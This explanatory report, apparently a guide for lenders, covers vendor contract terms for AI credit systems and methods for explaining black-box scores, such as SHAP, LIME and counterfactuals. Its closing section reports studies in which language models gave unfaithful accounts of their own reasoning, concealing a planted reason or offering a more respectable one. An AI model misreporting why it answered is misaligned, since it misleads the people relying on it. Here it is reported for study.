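| System builder | The model maker's general documentation | Training decisions and measures against bias |
| Deployer | The finished system, its instructions and its outputs | Much of the model maker's documentation |
| Affected person | Notice that a system helped with the decision, and an explanation on request | The documents behind that explanation |

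The system builder remains legally responsible for showing that the whole system complies, even though the model maker holds some of the evidence. Even with a closed model, the builder can document its own prompts, or remove one detail from a CV and measure how the score changes. If the model is open, the builder can also examine it directly.

Punzi and colleagues based this on the legal texts and did not measure what model makers hand over, so a helpful maker could provide more than the table suggests. They recommend written agreements to fill the gaps. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary terms for such agreements but had not done so when the researchers wrote their paper. According to a document from the Council of the European Union, official guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain are in preparation.

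### Clauses for the two vendors

For now, the lender has to write its own terms. A lawyer would need to adapt the sample wording below to local law.

A promise of "appropriate documentation" is too weak, because a short brochure might satisfy it. The contract should list the facts the lender wants:

> Before first use and with each new version, the Vendor will state in writing what the score predicts, how late a payment must be to count as a default, which borrowers and years the training data cover, and how the model performed in its latest tests.

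*Advanced Technology Operationalisation Framework for Financial Institutions & Vendors* (Savinykh and Bucicoiu, 2025) recommends separating help covered by the licence fee from work that costs extra. In its example, the fee would include product documentation, but a report on the quality of the customer's own data would need a separate agreement. This makes a dispute over payment less likely when the lender urgently needs help.

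The score vendor should send reasons with every score. If the lender has to ask for them months later, the vendor may have changed the model by then.

> With every score, the Vendor will return the value of each factor, the points it earned and the average points it earned for applicants who scored from 600 to 610. The Vendor will calculate these using the version that produced the score.

The lender could then choose the principal reasons by a method that American credit rules accept. It needs the document vendor to send the extracted figure, its place on the page and the probability of the reading. A vendor with a black-box model has no points to send, so its contract should specify the explanation method, the settings and how the vendor will check that the explanations are faithful.

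The lender also needs permission to test the system. Some software licences restrict benchmarking or attempts to find out how a product works, and a lender that sent in hundreds of altered payslips could breach such a licence.

> The Lender may test the product with real, altered or invented applications, keep the results, and show them to its advisers, regulators and courts. The test service will run the same version of the product as the live service.

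The contract should also set a price and volume for tests. Running 500 fixed applications five times a month takes 30,000 queries a year. An allowance of 50,000 would leave 20,000 for investigating disputed refusals.

#### Logs and versions

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers will have to keep any logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them as part of their records under financial services law. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. But companies that use a model through an online interface typically cannot see the provider's logs, as Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. The contract therefore has to cover those logs.

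> For every request, the Vendor will record the time, input, output, model version and settings. It will keep each record for 26 months and then delete it. During that period, it will supply the record within two working days of being asked.

The extra month allows for the time between the score and the lender's decision. The deletion date matters because the logs contain applicants' personal data.

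A log that names the version is more useful if someone can still run that version:

> The Vendor will use only the version named in Schedule 2. It will give 60 days' notice of any change, let the Lender run both versions during that time, and keep the old version usable for 26 months.

The document vendor may be unable to promise this if it rents its model from a company that retires old versions sooner. It can still promise to pass on any notice within five working days and to let the lender leave without penalty if the new version does worse on its tests. Urgent security fixes may need a shorter notice period. Schnurr distinguishes information that suppliers should volunteer from information they need only provide on request. Suppliers should volunteer information about model changes, because customers cannot ask about a change they have not heard of.

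#### Audits, complaints and trade secrets

An audit clause should say what can trigger an audit and what the auditor may see:

> An independent auditor, subject to a duty of confidentiality, may examine the model, its training records and its suppliers' documents once a year and after any error that affects more than 50 applicants.

A vendor with 40 customers will not want 40 audits a year. The lender can accept one shared audit if it can add its own questions and read the full findings.

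Complaints need quicker help than an annual audit can give. Suppose the lender has a month to answer an applicant and asks the document vendor a question that only the model maker can answer. If the model maker takes the 14 days that the code allows and the document vendor takes another ten, the lender has about six days to check the answer and write its letter. The code also covers questions about the model's general abilities and limits, so the model maker might not have to explain one misread payslip. The score vendor has no such excuse, because it runs its own formula:

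> Within five working days of a question about a decision, the Vendor will recalculate the score, confirm or correct the reasons, and make available an employee who can explain the calculation. It will give the same help in legal proceedings.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, disputed trade secrets go to the authority or court. An ordinary confidentiality clause could get in the way, and the lender may not have the information in the first place. The contract can solve both problems:

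> Nothing in this agreement prevents disclosure to a court or regulator. If the Vendor considers the information a trade secret, the Vendor will send it directly to the court or regulator within ten days, and the Lender need not see it.

Schnurr suggests a similar route for sensitive information under the AI Act, which is to send it to either a regulator or a trusted third party that checks it in confidence. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not provide for this. Companies could arrange for the third party by contract, but without official guidance, sending information to a regulator instead of the provider might not fulfil the supplier's duty.

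#### Subcontractors

The document vendor should also have to obtain help from its own suppliers:

> The Vendor will name every company whose model processes the Lender's data, and will obtain from each company the help the Vendor needs to meet this agreement. Before signing, the Vendor will tell the Lender which terms any of these companies has refused.

This follows the existing contracts up the supply chain, which Schnurr also favours for Article 25(4). Read literally, the article suggests that the provider should make a separate agreement with every supplier. Schnurr considers this impractical because a provider may not know all its suppliers, and a distant supplier may not know that its product is part of a high-risk system.

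He would also limit the legal duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. Suppliers could avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless their own marketing or other circumstances showed that they had accepted one. This reading would suit large technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that supported or contributed to the series that includes his paper. But his practical point is sound, because a company cannot sign an agreement with another company it cannot identify. If regulators adopt his narrow reading, customers will depend even more on terms like the one above.

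#### Remedies

It is difficult to prove how much money a missing explanation has cost. The contract should therefore set the consequences in advance:

> If reasons are missing or wrong for more than one score in 1,000 in any month, the fee for that month falls by 20%, and the Vendor will rescore everyone affected at its own expense. After two such months in a year, the Lender may end this contract without penalty.

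The fee reduction gives the vendor a reason to fix the problem, but only the rescoring helps applicants. The lender should also check the limit on the vendor's total liability. A limit of one year's fees may not cover the cost of reviewing thousands of refusals, so the lender could ask for a higher limit where the vendor has knowingly withheld information.

### Explanation Cards

A vendor can send an accurate explanation with every score and still mislead people. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in the account. She decides to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years.

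Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also work and that being two years older will not matter. With a complicated model, either assumption could be wrong, even though the bank's statement would still be true of someone with exactly $14,000 and otherwise identical details.

An Explanation Card adds the information a reader needs to rely on the explanation. For a counterfactual explanation, the researchers define three properties. In these definitions, f(x) is the score for a set of facts x, t is the pass mark, x₀ is the applicant's present situation and x_C is the suggested situation.

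- **Monotonicity** means that going further in the suggested direction also works. If x is in the region the card covers, raising a fact such as savings by any amount keeps f(x) at or above t.
- **Stability of the counterfactual** means that the advice survives other changes within stated limits. The card gives a lower and upper limit for each fact, and every x between them has f(x) ≥ t.
- **Stability around the input** means that the same advice works for similar people. Everyone within stated limits around x₀ fails now and would pass after making the same change, x_C − x₀.

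The researchers made a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount will also work, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could stop the advice from working.

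The lender could ask its score vendor for the same information. On the points scorecard, an income of 2,300 would bring the refused applicant to exactly 600. A card would include a warning that losing one point elsewhere, for example through higher outgoings, would mean another refusal. An income of 2,400 would give her five points to spare.

These limits are easy to calculate for a scorecard or a small decision tree. With a black box, the lender might have to test random sets of facts within the limits. If 3,000 sets all pass, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail. That result applies only to the kinds of applicants it sampled, and the test could still miss a small group that would fail.

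Günther and colleagues want the organisation that provides an explanation to say what people can conclude from it. A contract can require the vendor to do this on a card supplied with each explanation. The card should give the model version and an expiry date, because a later change to the model could make advice about reapplying wrong.

### Public templates

Public bodies have published terms and checklists that a private lender can borrow. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI come closest to what a lender needs. A group of public buyers first published them in 2023, with the European Commission's support. The 2023 clauses require the supplier to help explain an individual result on request, including at least the key factors and the changes to the input that would lead to a different result. A March 2025 revision took account of the final AI Act and has a full version for high-risk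 systems and a lighter one for others.

American federal guidance is less demanding. The White House budget office's Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers matters such as data rights, dependence on one vendor and continued monitoring. Its Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers language models and directs agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report problems, and documentation of the model, system or data. These would help the lender assess a document reader, but the memorandum does not require reasons for individual outputs.

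IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from an international engineering association, describes how to buy AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It is more useful for planning the purchase than for writing contract clauses.

A US health-technology rule has a more detailed list of things to ask for. Since January 2025, it has required certified health-record software to show users up to 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools that the developer supplies, such as the tool's purpose, training data and test results. The US health department proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so a buyer should check its status before citing it as law. The list remains a good starting point for a documentation clause.

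### What vendors accept

A small lender may have little power to insist on any of this. At the prices quoted earlier, reading 10,000 applications with a large language model costs about $250, and a model maker has no reason to negotiate over that amount. The document vendor probably earns more from the lender and has competitors that could replace it. The lender should therefore negotiate with the document vendor and let the vendor deal with the model maker.

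The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how open large model makers are by scoring them out of 100 on the information they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the questions also changed. These scores do not show what companies will tell a paying customer in confidence. Published terms can also restrict what customers do. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review.

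Organizations sometimes acquire AI without negotiating a contract for it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), based on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, found that cities could acquire AI without their usual bidding process, for example through small purchases. A lender has the same problem if a software company adds an AI feature to a product the lender already uses. The lender can require its staff to treat such an update as a new purchase.

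Savinykh and Bucicoiu argue that vendors have their own reasons to cooperate, since banks may reject a vendor that cannot meet their standards for managing models, and a vendor with standard documents does not have to answer similar questions for every customer. This is plausible, but the two practitioners offer it as opinion and do not measure how often cooperative vendors win more business. Lenders could test the claim by agreeing on a common list of questions and refusing to consider bids that leave them blank.

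The lender should also decide which terms it can give up. It cannot lawfully refuse an applicant without giving specific reasons, so it should not buy a score that comes without them. It should also insist on seeing where the document reader got each figure. It can more easily give up an audit right if it has good test access and a record of versions.

A vague term can be useless even if the vendor accepts it. If the contract promises "meaningful explanations", the vendor can send a generic paragraph and claim to have complied. Before signing, the lender can ask the score vendor to explain 20 past refusals. If the lender's analyst can recalculate all 20 scores from those explanations, the contract can require the same standard for every later score. It also helps to name the legal duty behind each request, because Schnurr interprets Article 25(4) as letting suppliers decline requests that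 are not necessary for a specific obligation, and vendors may take the same view in other negotiations.

The lender also needs people who can use its rights. Savinykh and Bucicoiu cite a survey by Luxembourg's financial regulator in which only 56% of AI uses were rated good or very good for how easy they were to audit. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for hiring systems has 488 questions, more than a small lender could sensibly work through for each purchase. The checklist has also not yet been evaluated with users in real settings.

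Savinykh and Bucicoiu suggest that vendors commit some of their technical experts' time to customers. A small lender might gain more from five days of this help a year than from an audit right it cannot afford to use. The vendor's experts have an interest in defending their product, though, so someone at the lender should know enough to check their answers. Before the system goes live, that person can rehearse a complaint by inventing an applicant, requesting the log, reasons and recalculation, and checking whether they arrive on time.

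## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Until the lender has a scorecard it can read, it has to explain refusals under its present score by submitting applications and studying the results. It can do this in four main ways. LIME fits a simple formula to the scores of similar applications. SHAP divides the difference between two scores among the facts that produced it. Counterfactual search looks for changes to the application that would reverse the decision. A global surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the whole original model.

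A model small enough to work out by hand shows how their answers differ:

score = 700 − 60L − 40H − 30LH

L is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment, and H is 1 if she has a short credit history. Each is otherwise 0. The last term subtracts another 30 points if she has both. This small model has its own cut-off of 620.

| | Long history (H = 0) | Short history (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No late payment (L = 0)** | 700 | 660 |
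| **Late payment (L = 1)** | 640 | 570 |

An applicant with both problems scores 570, so the lender refuses her. It would have approved her if she had had only one of them. The vendor keeps the formula secret, and the lender sees only the scores.

### Fitting a line near one applicant

LIME relies on the idea that even a complicated model behaves almost like a simple one when an application changes only a little. It has four steps:

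1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Send them to the model and record their scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, with larger weights for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores, so that the copies with the largest weights count most.

The formula has the form g(z) = a + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d, where z₁ to z_d are the facts in a copy z. The fit chooses a and the b's to minimise this total over all the copies:

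Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for the copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. The b's are the explanation. Many versions also keep the formula short by limiting how many facts it can use.

With two yes/no facts, only four records are possible. Suppose the applicant's own record has a weight of 1, a record with one change w, and the record with both changes w². LIME then gives late payment an effect of −60 − 30/(1 + w) and short history an effect of −40 − 30/(1 + w).

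| Weight after one change (w) | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all records count equally) | −75 | −55 |
| 0.25 | −84 | −64 |
| 0.01 (almost only her own record counts) | −90 | −70 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the lender defines "similar". This definition can matter much more for amounts such as income. Suppose a score jumps by 40 points when income reaches 2,000, and an applicant earns 1,900. LIME will show no effect of income if the incomes in the copies stay within 50 of hers, but a large effect if they vary by up to 500 either way.

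Each copy costs one query, and a stable fit can take hundreds or thousands.

### Dividing up the gap

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players. It is one of the methods financial institutions in Britain use most, according to survey results cited by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

The calculation starts from a baseline, here a clean applicant who scores 700. It replaces the baseline's facts with the refused applicant's one at a time and records each change in the score. The order of replacement can affect how much each fact changes the score, so the calculation averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

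| Order | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 700 → 640, or −60 | 640 → 570, or −70 |
| Short history first | 660 → 570, or −90 | 700 → 660, or −40 |
| **Average** | **−75** | **−55** |

The two averages add up to −130, the whole gap between 700 and 570. For d facts, the Shapley value of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of facts other than i, and |S| is the number of facts in the set. v(S) is the score the model gives when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With two facts, each fraction is one half.

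A simpler method starts from the applicant's own record and removes one problem at a time. She would score 90 points higher, at 660, without the late payment, and 70 points higher, at 640, with a long history. These differences total 160, more than the gap of 130, because each includes the 30 points she loses for having both problems. SHAP splits those 30 points equally between the two problems. *GRANITE* (2026), which studies conflicts between explanation methods, identifies how methods treat combined effects as one of the two main sources of disagreement.

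Both sets of numbers are correct, but people can easily mistake one for the other. Someone who reads −75 for late payment might expect the applicant to score 645 without it, when she would actually score 660. The mistake could matter a lot with this second model:

score = 700 − 110L − 90H + 70LH

It also gives her a score of 570, with Shapley values of −75 and −55. But without the late payment she would score only 610, and with a long history only 590, so neither change alone would get her the loan. She therefore cannot tell from the Shapley values whether fixing one problem would be enough.

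Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases more than the score alone does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth models in general but informative if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. A lender with black-box access usually does not know whether its vendor's model is simple enough for an explanation to be informative, so it needs to test more than one point.

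SHAP can also take many queries. An exact calculation with 20 facts and one baseline needs 2²⁰, or about a million. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) cut this to 64 by sorting the facts in a credit file into six groups and replacing each group as a whole. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others, so each explanation takes about 3,200 queries. A lender with 20,000 test queries to spare each year, as in the sample contract, could explain six refusals this way.

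Most SHAP software estimates the values from a sample. Even then, using 100 baseline records and 1,024 combinations of facts takes 102,400 queries for one applicant.

### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual search looks for the application x′ that is closest to the real one, x, and would pass:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 620

The refused applicant has two answers, because removing the late payment and lengthening the history are each a single change. To choose between them, the lender would have to decide which change is smaller, and nothing in the model determines that. The same problem arises when the lender compares 100 more in monthly income with six more months in a job. For this applicant, the lender can avoid an arbitrary choice by giving her both answers.

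With 20 yes/no facts, the lender can try all 20 single changes and all 190 pairs in 210 queries. Amounts such as income have too many possible values for this, so software usually searches by trial and improvement. This search may return a change that works but is not the smallest.

Different search methods often produce different counterfactuals. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examined about 92,000 explanations and found "alarmingly high" disagreement. When there are several counterfactuals, whoever provides the explanation can choose one that includes or leaves out a particular fact. A lender should therefore write down its rule for choosing before it sees the results. It can then confirm the chosen counterfactual with a single query to the model.

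### Imitating the whole model

To build a global surrogate, the lender collects past applications with the vendor's scores and trains a readable model to predict those scores, not whether applicants repaid. If the current version of the vendor's model has already scored the applications, the lender doesn't need to query it again.

Suppose 20% of applicants have a late payment and 30% have a short history, and neither makes the other more likely. The best linear surrogate for the first model is then:

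score ≈ 701.8 − 69L − 46H

The additive approximation accounts for 98% of the variation in scores. But it gives the refused applicant 586.8, almost 17 points too many, because it has no term for applicants who have both problems. A small decision tree that asks about late payments and then about history would reproduce all four scores exactly. With hundreds of facts about each applicant, an exact tree could be too large to read. The BIS cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules.

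A surrogate can also predict the right scores from the wrong facts. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree in their predictions can still differ in which facts affect those predictions. If almost everyone with a short credit history is under 25, a surrogate could use age instead of credit history and still match nearly every score. The lender might then tell applicants that their age counted against them, even though the vendor's model never used it.

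| Method | Main choices | Queries with 20 yes/no facts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which copies to make and how to weight them | One per copy, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | Baseline and grouping of facts | About a million per baseline record, or 64 with six groups |
| Counterfactual search | Distance and allowed changes | 210 for every change of one or two facts |
| Global surrogate | Type and size of model, and which cases to train it on | One per training case without a score, then none |

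### Which answer suits whom

In the United States, a lender's refusal notice needs to give the principal reasons. Here the lender should list both the late payment and the short history. If the model used 30 facts instead of two, the lender would need a method for choosing the few that matter most. Shapley values work for this if the baseline is people who narrowly passed, which Regulation B allows.

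In Europe, the lender could add a counterfactual, such as "Without the late payment, you would have scored 660 and we would have approved the loan." The applicant would then know to check whether she really paid late.

A staff member who doubts one fact needs to know what happens when only that fact changes. If the applicant shows that her payment arrived on time, the relevant figure is her corrected score of 660. A loan officer who saw the Shapley value of −75 could mistakenly add 75 points back to her original score instead. The result would be too low, and with a higher cut-off of 650 the officer would wrongly refuse her again. Submitting the corrected application is simpler.

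A validator needs to know how the model treats everyone. A surrogate gives a first overview, and a direct test can show whether two facts have a combined effect:

570 − 640 − 660 + 700 = −30

The validator has found the hidden term in the formula with four queries. For 20 yes/no facts, testing every pair against a clean baseline would take 211 queries: the baseline, 20 single changes and 190 pairs. The validator can then ask the vendor why the model deducts an extra 30 points when a borrower has both problems, and check whether such borrowers default more often.

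The BIS notes that American guidance from 2011, since replaced, accepted that banks lacking full information about a vendor's product might have to rely more on such sensitivity tests and on comparisons with other models.

Validators may also want to know whether a fact adds any information about the risk of default beyond the rest of the application. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of applicants who look alike apart from their card borrowing and have a 10% chance of default. If knowing one applicant's card borrowing raises her chance to 20%, her odds of default have risen from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, or by a factor of 2.25.

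To estimate this for a real model, the researchers train a second model to predict the first one's default probabilities without the card information, then compare the two predictions. In a simulation with known answers, this was more accurate than training separate models on actual defaults. The method depends on the original model being accurate and requires the vendor to supply probabilities. The researchers warn that the result does not explain why an applicant was refused, because it measures information about default, not what lowered the applicant's score.

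### How the comparison group changes the reasons

The refused applicant's main problem depends on whom the lender compares her with. Late payment counts most if she is compared with a clean applicant, or with the average of all applicants in the surrogate example. But the people who only just passed, with scores of 640, also have late payments, along with long histories. She differs from them only in the length of her history, so that accounts for the entire 70-point gap.

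| Comparison group | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Clean applicants (700) | −75 | −55 |
| All applicants (average 674) | −64 | −41 |
| Applicants who just passed (640) | 0 | −70 |

Regulation B's commentary accepts both of the last two groups, so a lender could defend either order. But a lender that used only the last row might leave out her late payment, even though she would have passed without it.

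Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit files to test how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. For 400 refused applicants in each of five simulations, they calculated Shapley values twice, once against 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed, and once against the 50 from that group whom the model treated most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation, it changed for 7%.

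One applicant had a serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. In a comparison with randomly chosen people, late payments were the main reason and her card borrowing counted slightly in her favour. Everyone in the more similar group had late payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card borrowing became the main reason. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large. They also designed the data behind the 32% figure, and real credit files might give a different figure.

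The mathematics of Shapley values cannot show which group is right. The lender should choose one in advance, use it for everyone and record the choice. If another fact would come first under a different reasonable group, including both facts in the notice is safer.

### When methods and repeat runs disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen this happen. To judge whether explanations disagreed, most compared which facts ranked highest, the order of those facts, or whether a fact counted for or against someone.

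The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, which has 20 facts about each person, compared with seven in COMPAS. A lender with black-box access would not face all of these conflicts, because it could use only two of the six methods, LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four need the model's gradients, which the lender cannot see.

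When researchers showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide between them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense until people agree on the assumptions. The review traces many disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the neighbourhood and what it means for a fact to be "absent". This fits the small model, where −75 and −90 are correct answers to different questions. So a lender that gets conflicting explanations should first check whether the methods measure the same thing.

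That does not help when a single method gives different explanations for the same prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions from the same trained models. Each run filled in absent facts from a different sample of 100 past records. For a neural network for tabular data, tested on 9,000 cases from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the fact ranked most important differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs.

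Results were much steadier with the same kind of network on German credit data, where the usual leading fact stayed first in about 96% of runs. Instability is most likely when several facts have nearly equal effects. A fact at −31 can easily change places with one at −30, but late payment and short history are 20 points apart, so they are less likely to swap. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

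A more stable method can also be less accurate. Hwang and colleagues summarised the past records into clusters, which made repeat runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three facts differed by more than the researchers' threshold from those calculated with all the records in 89% of comparisons. With ordinary random samples, the figure was 6%. Using the same random sample every time would similarly hide the instability.

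Retraining the model can change the reasons too. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) tests for this by training 100 versions of a credit card default model from different random starting points and comparing how SHAP ranks the facts by importance in each version. A lender with only black-box access cannot do this, but it could ask the vendor to run a smaller test before each update.

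### Impossible applicants and unusable advice

LIME and SHAP both create applications that nobody submitted, and some of them could not exist. Suppose a past applicant owed 1,000 on a card with a limit of 5,000, and so was using 20% of it. If the software replaces only her balance with another applicant's 4,500, the new record still lists her usage as 20%, when it should be 90%. The vendor's model was probably never trained on such a record, and its score for it may mean very little.

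The lender can avoid this particular problem by changing the balance, limit and usage together, as Sudjianto and Burakov do. They did not check for implausible combinations across groups of related facts, such as a very young applicant with a very long credit history. In their simulation, the model was about as accurate on the mixed records as on ordinary refused applicants. Facts may be more strongly linked in real data, so the lender should still check a sample of the records its software creates.

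Another approach fills in missing facts using only people who resemble the applicant in the remaining ones. This makes the records more realistic, but it requires a lot of data and can attribute part of a decision to a fact the model never uses. If young people usually have short credit histories, the method could attribute part of the effect of a short history to age. *GRANITE* identifies this as the other source of disagreement. It also makes the approach risky for an American refusal notice, whose reasons must relate to factors the model actually scored.

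A counterfactual can describe a realistic person and still be useless as advice. The refused applicant cannot become younger or undo a genuine late payment, and she can lengthen her credit history or her time in her present job only by waiting. The lender can reduce this problem by marking each fact as changeable now, changeable with time or fixed, and searching only for counterfactuals that leave the fixed facts unchanged.

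But the lender should keep its advice to the applicant separate from its reasons for refusing her. A late payment belongs in the refusal notice even if she can do nothing about it, because it lowered her score and the record might be wrong. If she has to wait before reapplying, the lender should test a complete future application, updating her age and debts as well as her credit history.

### Checks before sending an explanation

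The BIS warns that developers can build models that make explanations based on inputs and outputs misleading. The lender can run three checks to catch many ordinary errors, though none proves that a vendor is honest.

#### Fidelity on new cases

When the lender builds a surrogate, it should hold back some applications and compare the surrogate's scores on them with the vendor's. Suppose it holds back 1,000, and the linear surrogate above is off by an average of only four points. The error is 17 points for the 60 or so applicants who have both problems, and they are the only ones the model refuses. The lender should therefore report the error separately for refused applicants and for those near the cut-off.

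It can check LIME on new copies of the application that were not used in the fit. It should also compare LIME's line with the applicant's own score. When all four records count equally, the line gives her 577.5 instead of 570.

The lender cannot use the total as a similar check on SHAP. Exact Shapley values always add up to the gap between the two scores, even if the lender has chosen an unsuitable baseline.

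Researchers also have not agreed on a single measure of fidelity. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several measures on explanations of models that use tabular data and finds that the measures conflict. The lender should choose a measure that matches how it will use the explanation. For a letter telling someone what lowered their score, it matters more that the listed facts change the score than that 30 minor facts are in the right order.

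#### Repeat runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs instead of treating one as definitive. The lender could explain 50 past refusals 20 times each, with a new random sample each time. If late payment is an applicant's leading fact in 19 of the 20 runs, the result is stable enough to use. If it leads in 11 and short history leads in the other nine, the lender should treat them as tied or use larger samples.

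This could take millions of queries, so the lender may need a special allowance from the vendor. The lender could run the full test once for each version of the model to find out how large a sample it needs, and then repeat only a few runs for an individual complaint.

#### Changing an input

The most direct check is to change a fact and see whether the score moves as the explanation suggests. This table compares the small model's actual changes with what a reader might expect from each explanation:

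| | Late payment removed | History lengthened | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual change** | **+90** | **+70** | **+130** |
| LIME, all records equal | +75 | +55 | +130 |
| LIME, w = 0.01 | +90 | +70 | +159 |
| Shapley values, clean baseline | +75 | +55 | +130 |
| Linear surrogate | +69 | +46 | +115 |

No explanation gets all three changes right, because none has a separate term for the combination. The lender learned the actual changes from only four queries.

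The check can also show that an explanation gets the direction of an effect wrong. In their work on Explanation Cards, Günther and colleagues used SHAP to examine a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values seemed to rise with age, suggesting that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But when the researchers changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had also changed the contributions of other inputs, which the plot did not show.

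A lender can run the same test on income by submitting the application with incomes from 1,500 to 2,500 in steps of 100, which takes 11 queries. That is few enough to repeat the test for every main reason in a disputed refusal. To test both its models, the lender should alter the payslip as well as the income figure, because *AI Supply Chains* shows that explanations can become less accurate as they pass along a chain.

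The lender should not remove a fact from the letter just because changing that fact alone makes no difference to the score. Suppose a model takes off 130 points if an applicant has a late payment, a short credit history or both. An applicant with both who scores 570 would still score 570 if only one were fixed, so each fact would seem to have no effect when tested separately. The lender would find the reasons for the low score only by changing both facts together.

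## Explaining a vendor's language model

The methods used to explain scores do not adapt well to the lender's document reader. A scoring model takes a few dozen facts and normally returns the same number each time, while the document reader takes pages of text. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP on language models that predicted whether borrowers would repay. With 21 facts about each loan, one explanation took about 440 queries. By the same formula, a 2,000-word bank statement would take about 40,000 queries if every word counted as a fact. Deleting words one by one also creates documents that no bank would issue.

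The output can change between runs, too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of a model's explanations should allow for this instead of treating a single run as conclusive. If the reader returns 1,900 on eighteen runs and 2,400 on two, an explanation of one run may not fit the next.

A language model can also write an explanation of itself that reads well but may be untrue. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, describe a summary that ChatGPT wrote of one of their own papers. The summary contained made-up author names and listed three dimensions for a framework that had two. The paper's first author nearly missed the second mistake, and a loan officer reading about an unfamiliar applicant would be less likely to notice such an error.

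### Asking the model for its reasons

The lender can ask the reader why it recorded 1,900. But the answer is newly written text, and it may give the reason people usually give for such a figure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on memorised patterns for numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

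AlMarri and colleagues found similar problems with loans. They asked four small open models whether each of 12 numerical facts would raise, lower or not affect the chance of repayment, then compared the answers with the SHAP values. The answers matched for 25% to 67% of the facts, depending on the model and the prompt, while random guessing would match about 33%. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to the names of the facts. Larger models might do better, and the questions were about each fact's general effect, not its effect for one borrower. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) sensibly treats a model's reasons as unverified claims.

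Models can also leave out a known cause when they explain an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into this reasoning telling the model to omit an obvious item from a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The three open models they tested then usually omitted it. When the inserted reason was absurd (a hatred of humans), the models mentioned it in only 1%, 5% and 18% of their later explanations. When it was plausible, the figures were 14%, 35% and 71%. When the models didn't mention the inserted reason, they tended to give a more respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Few real errors start with a planted sentence, so these rates may not apply to payslips, but they show that asking a model why it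 gave an answer is a poor way to find the cause.

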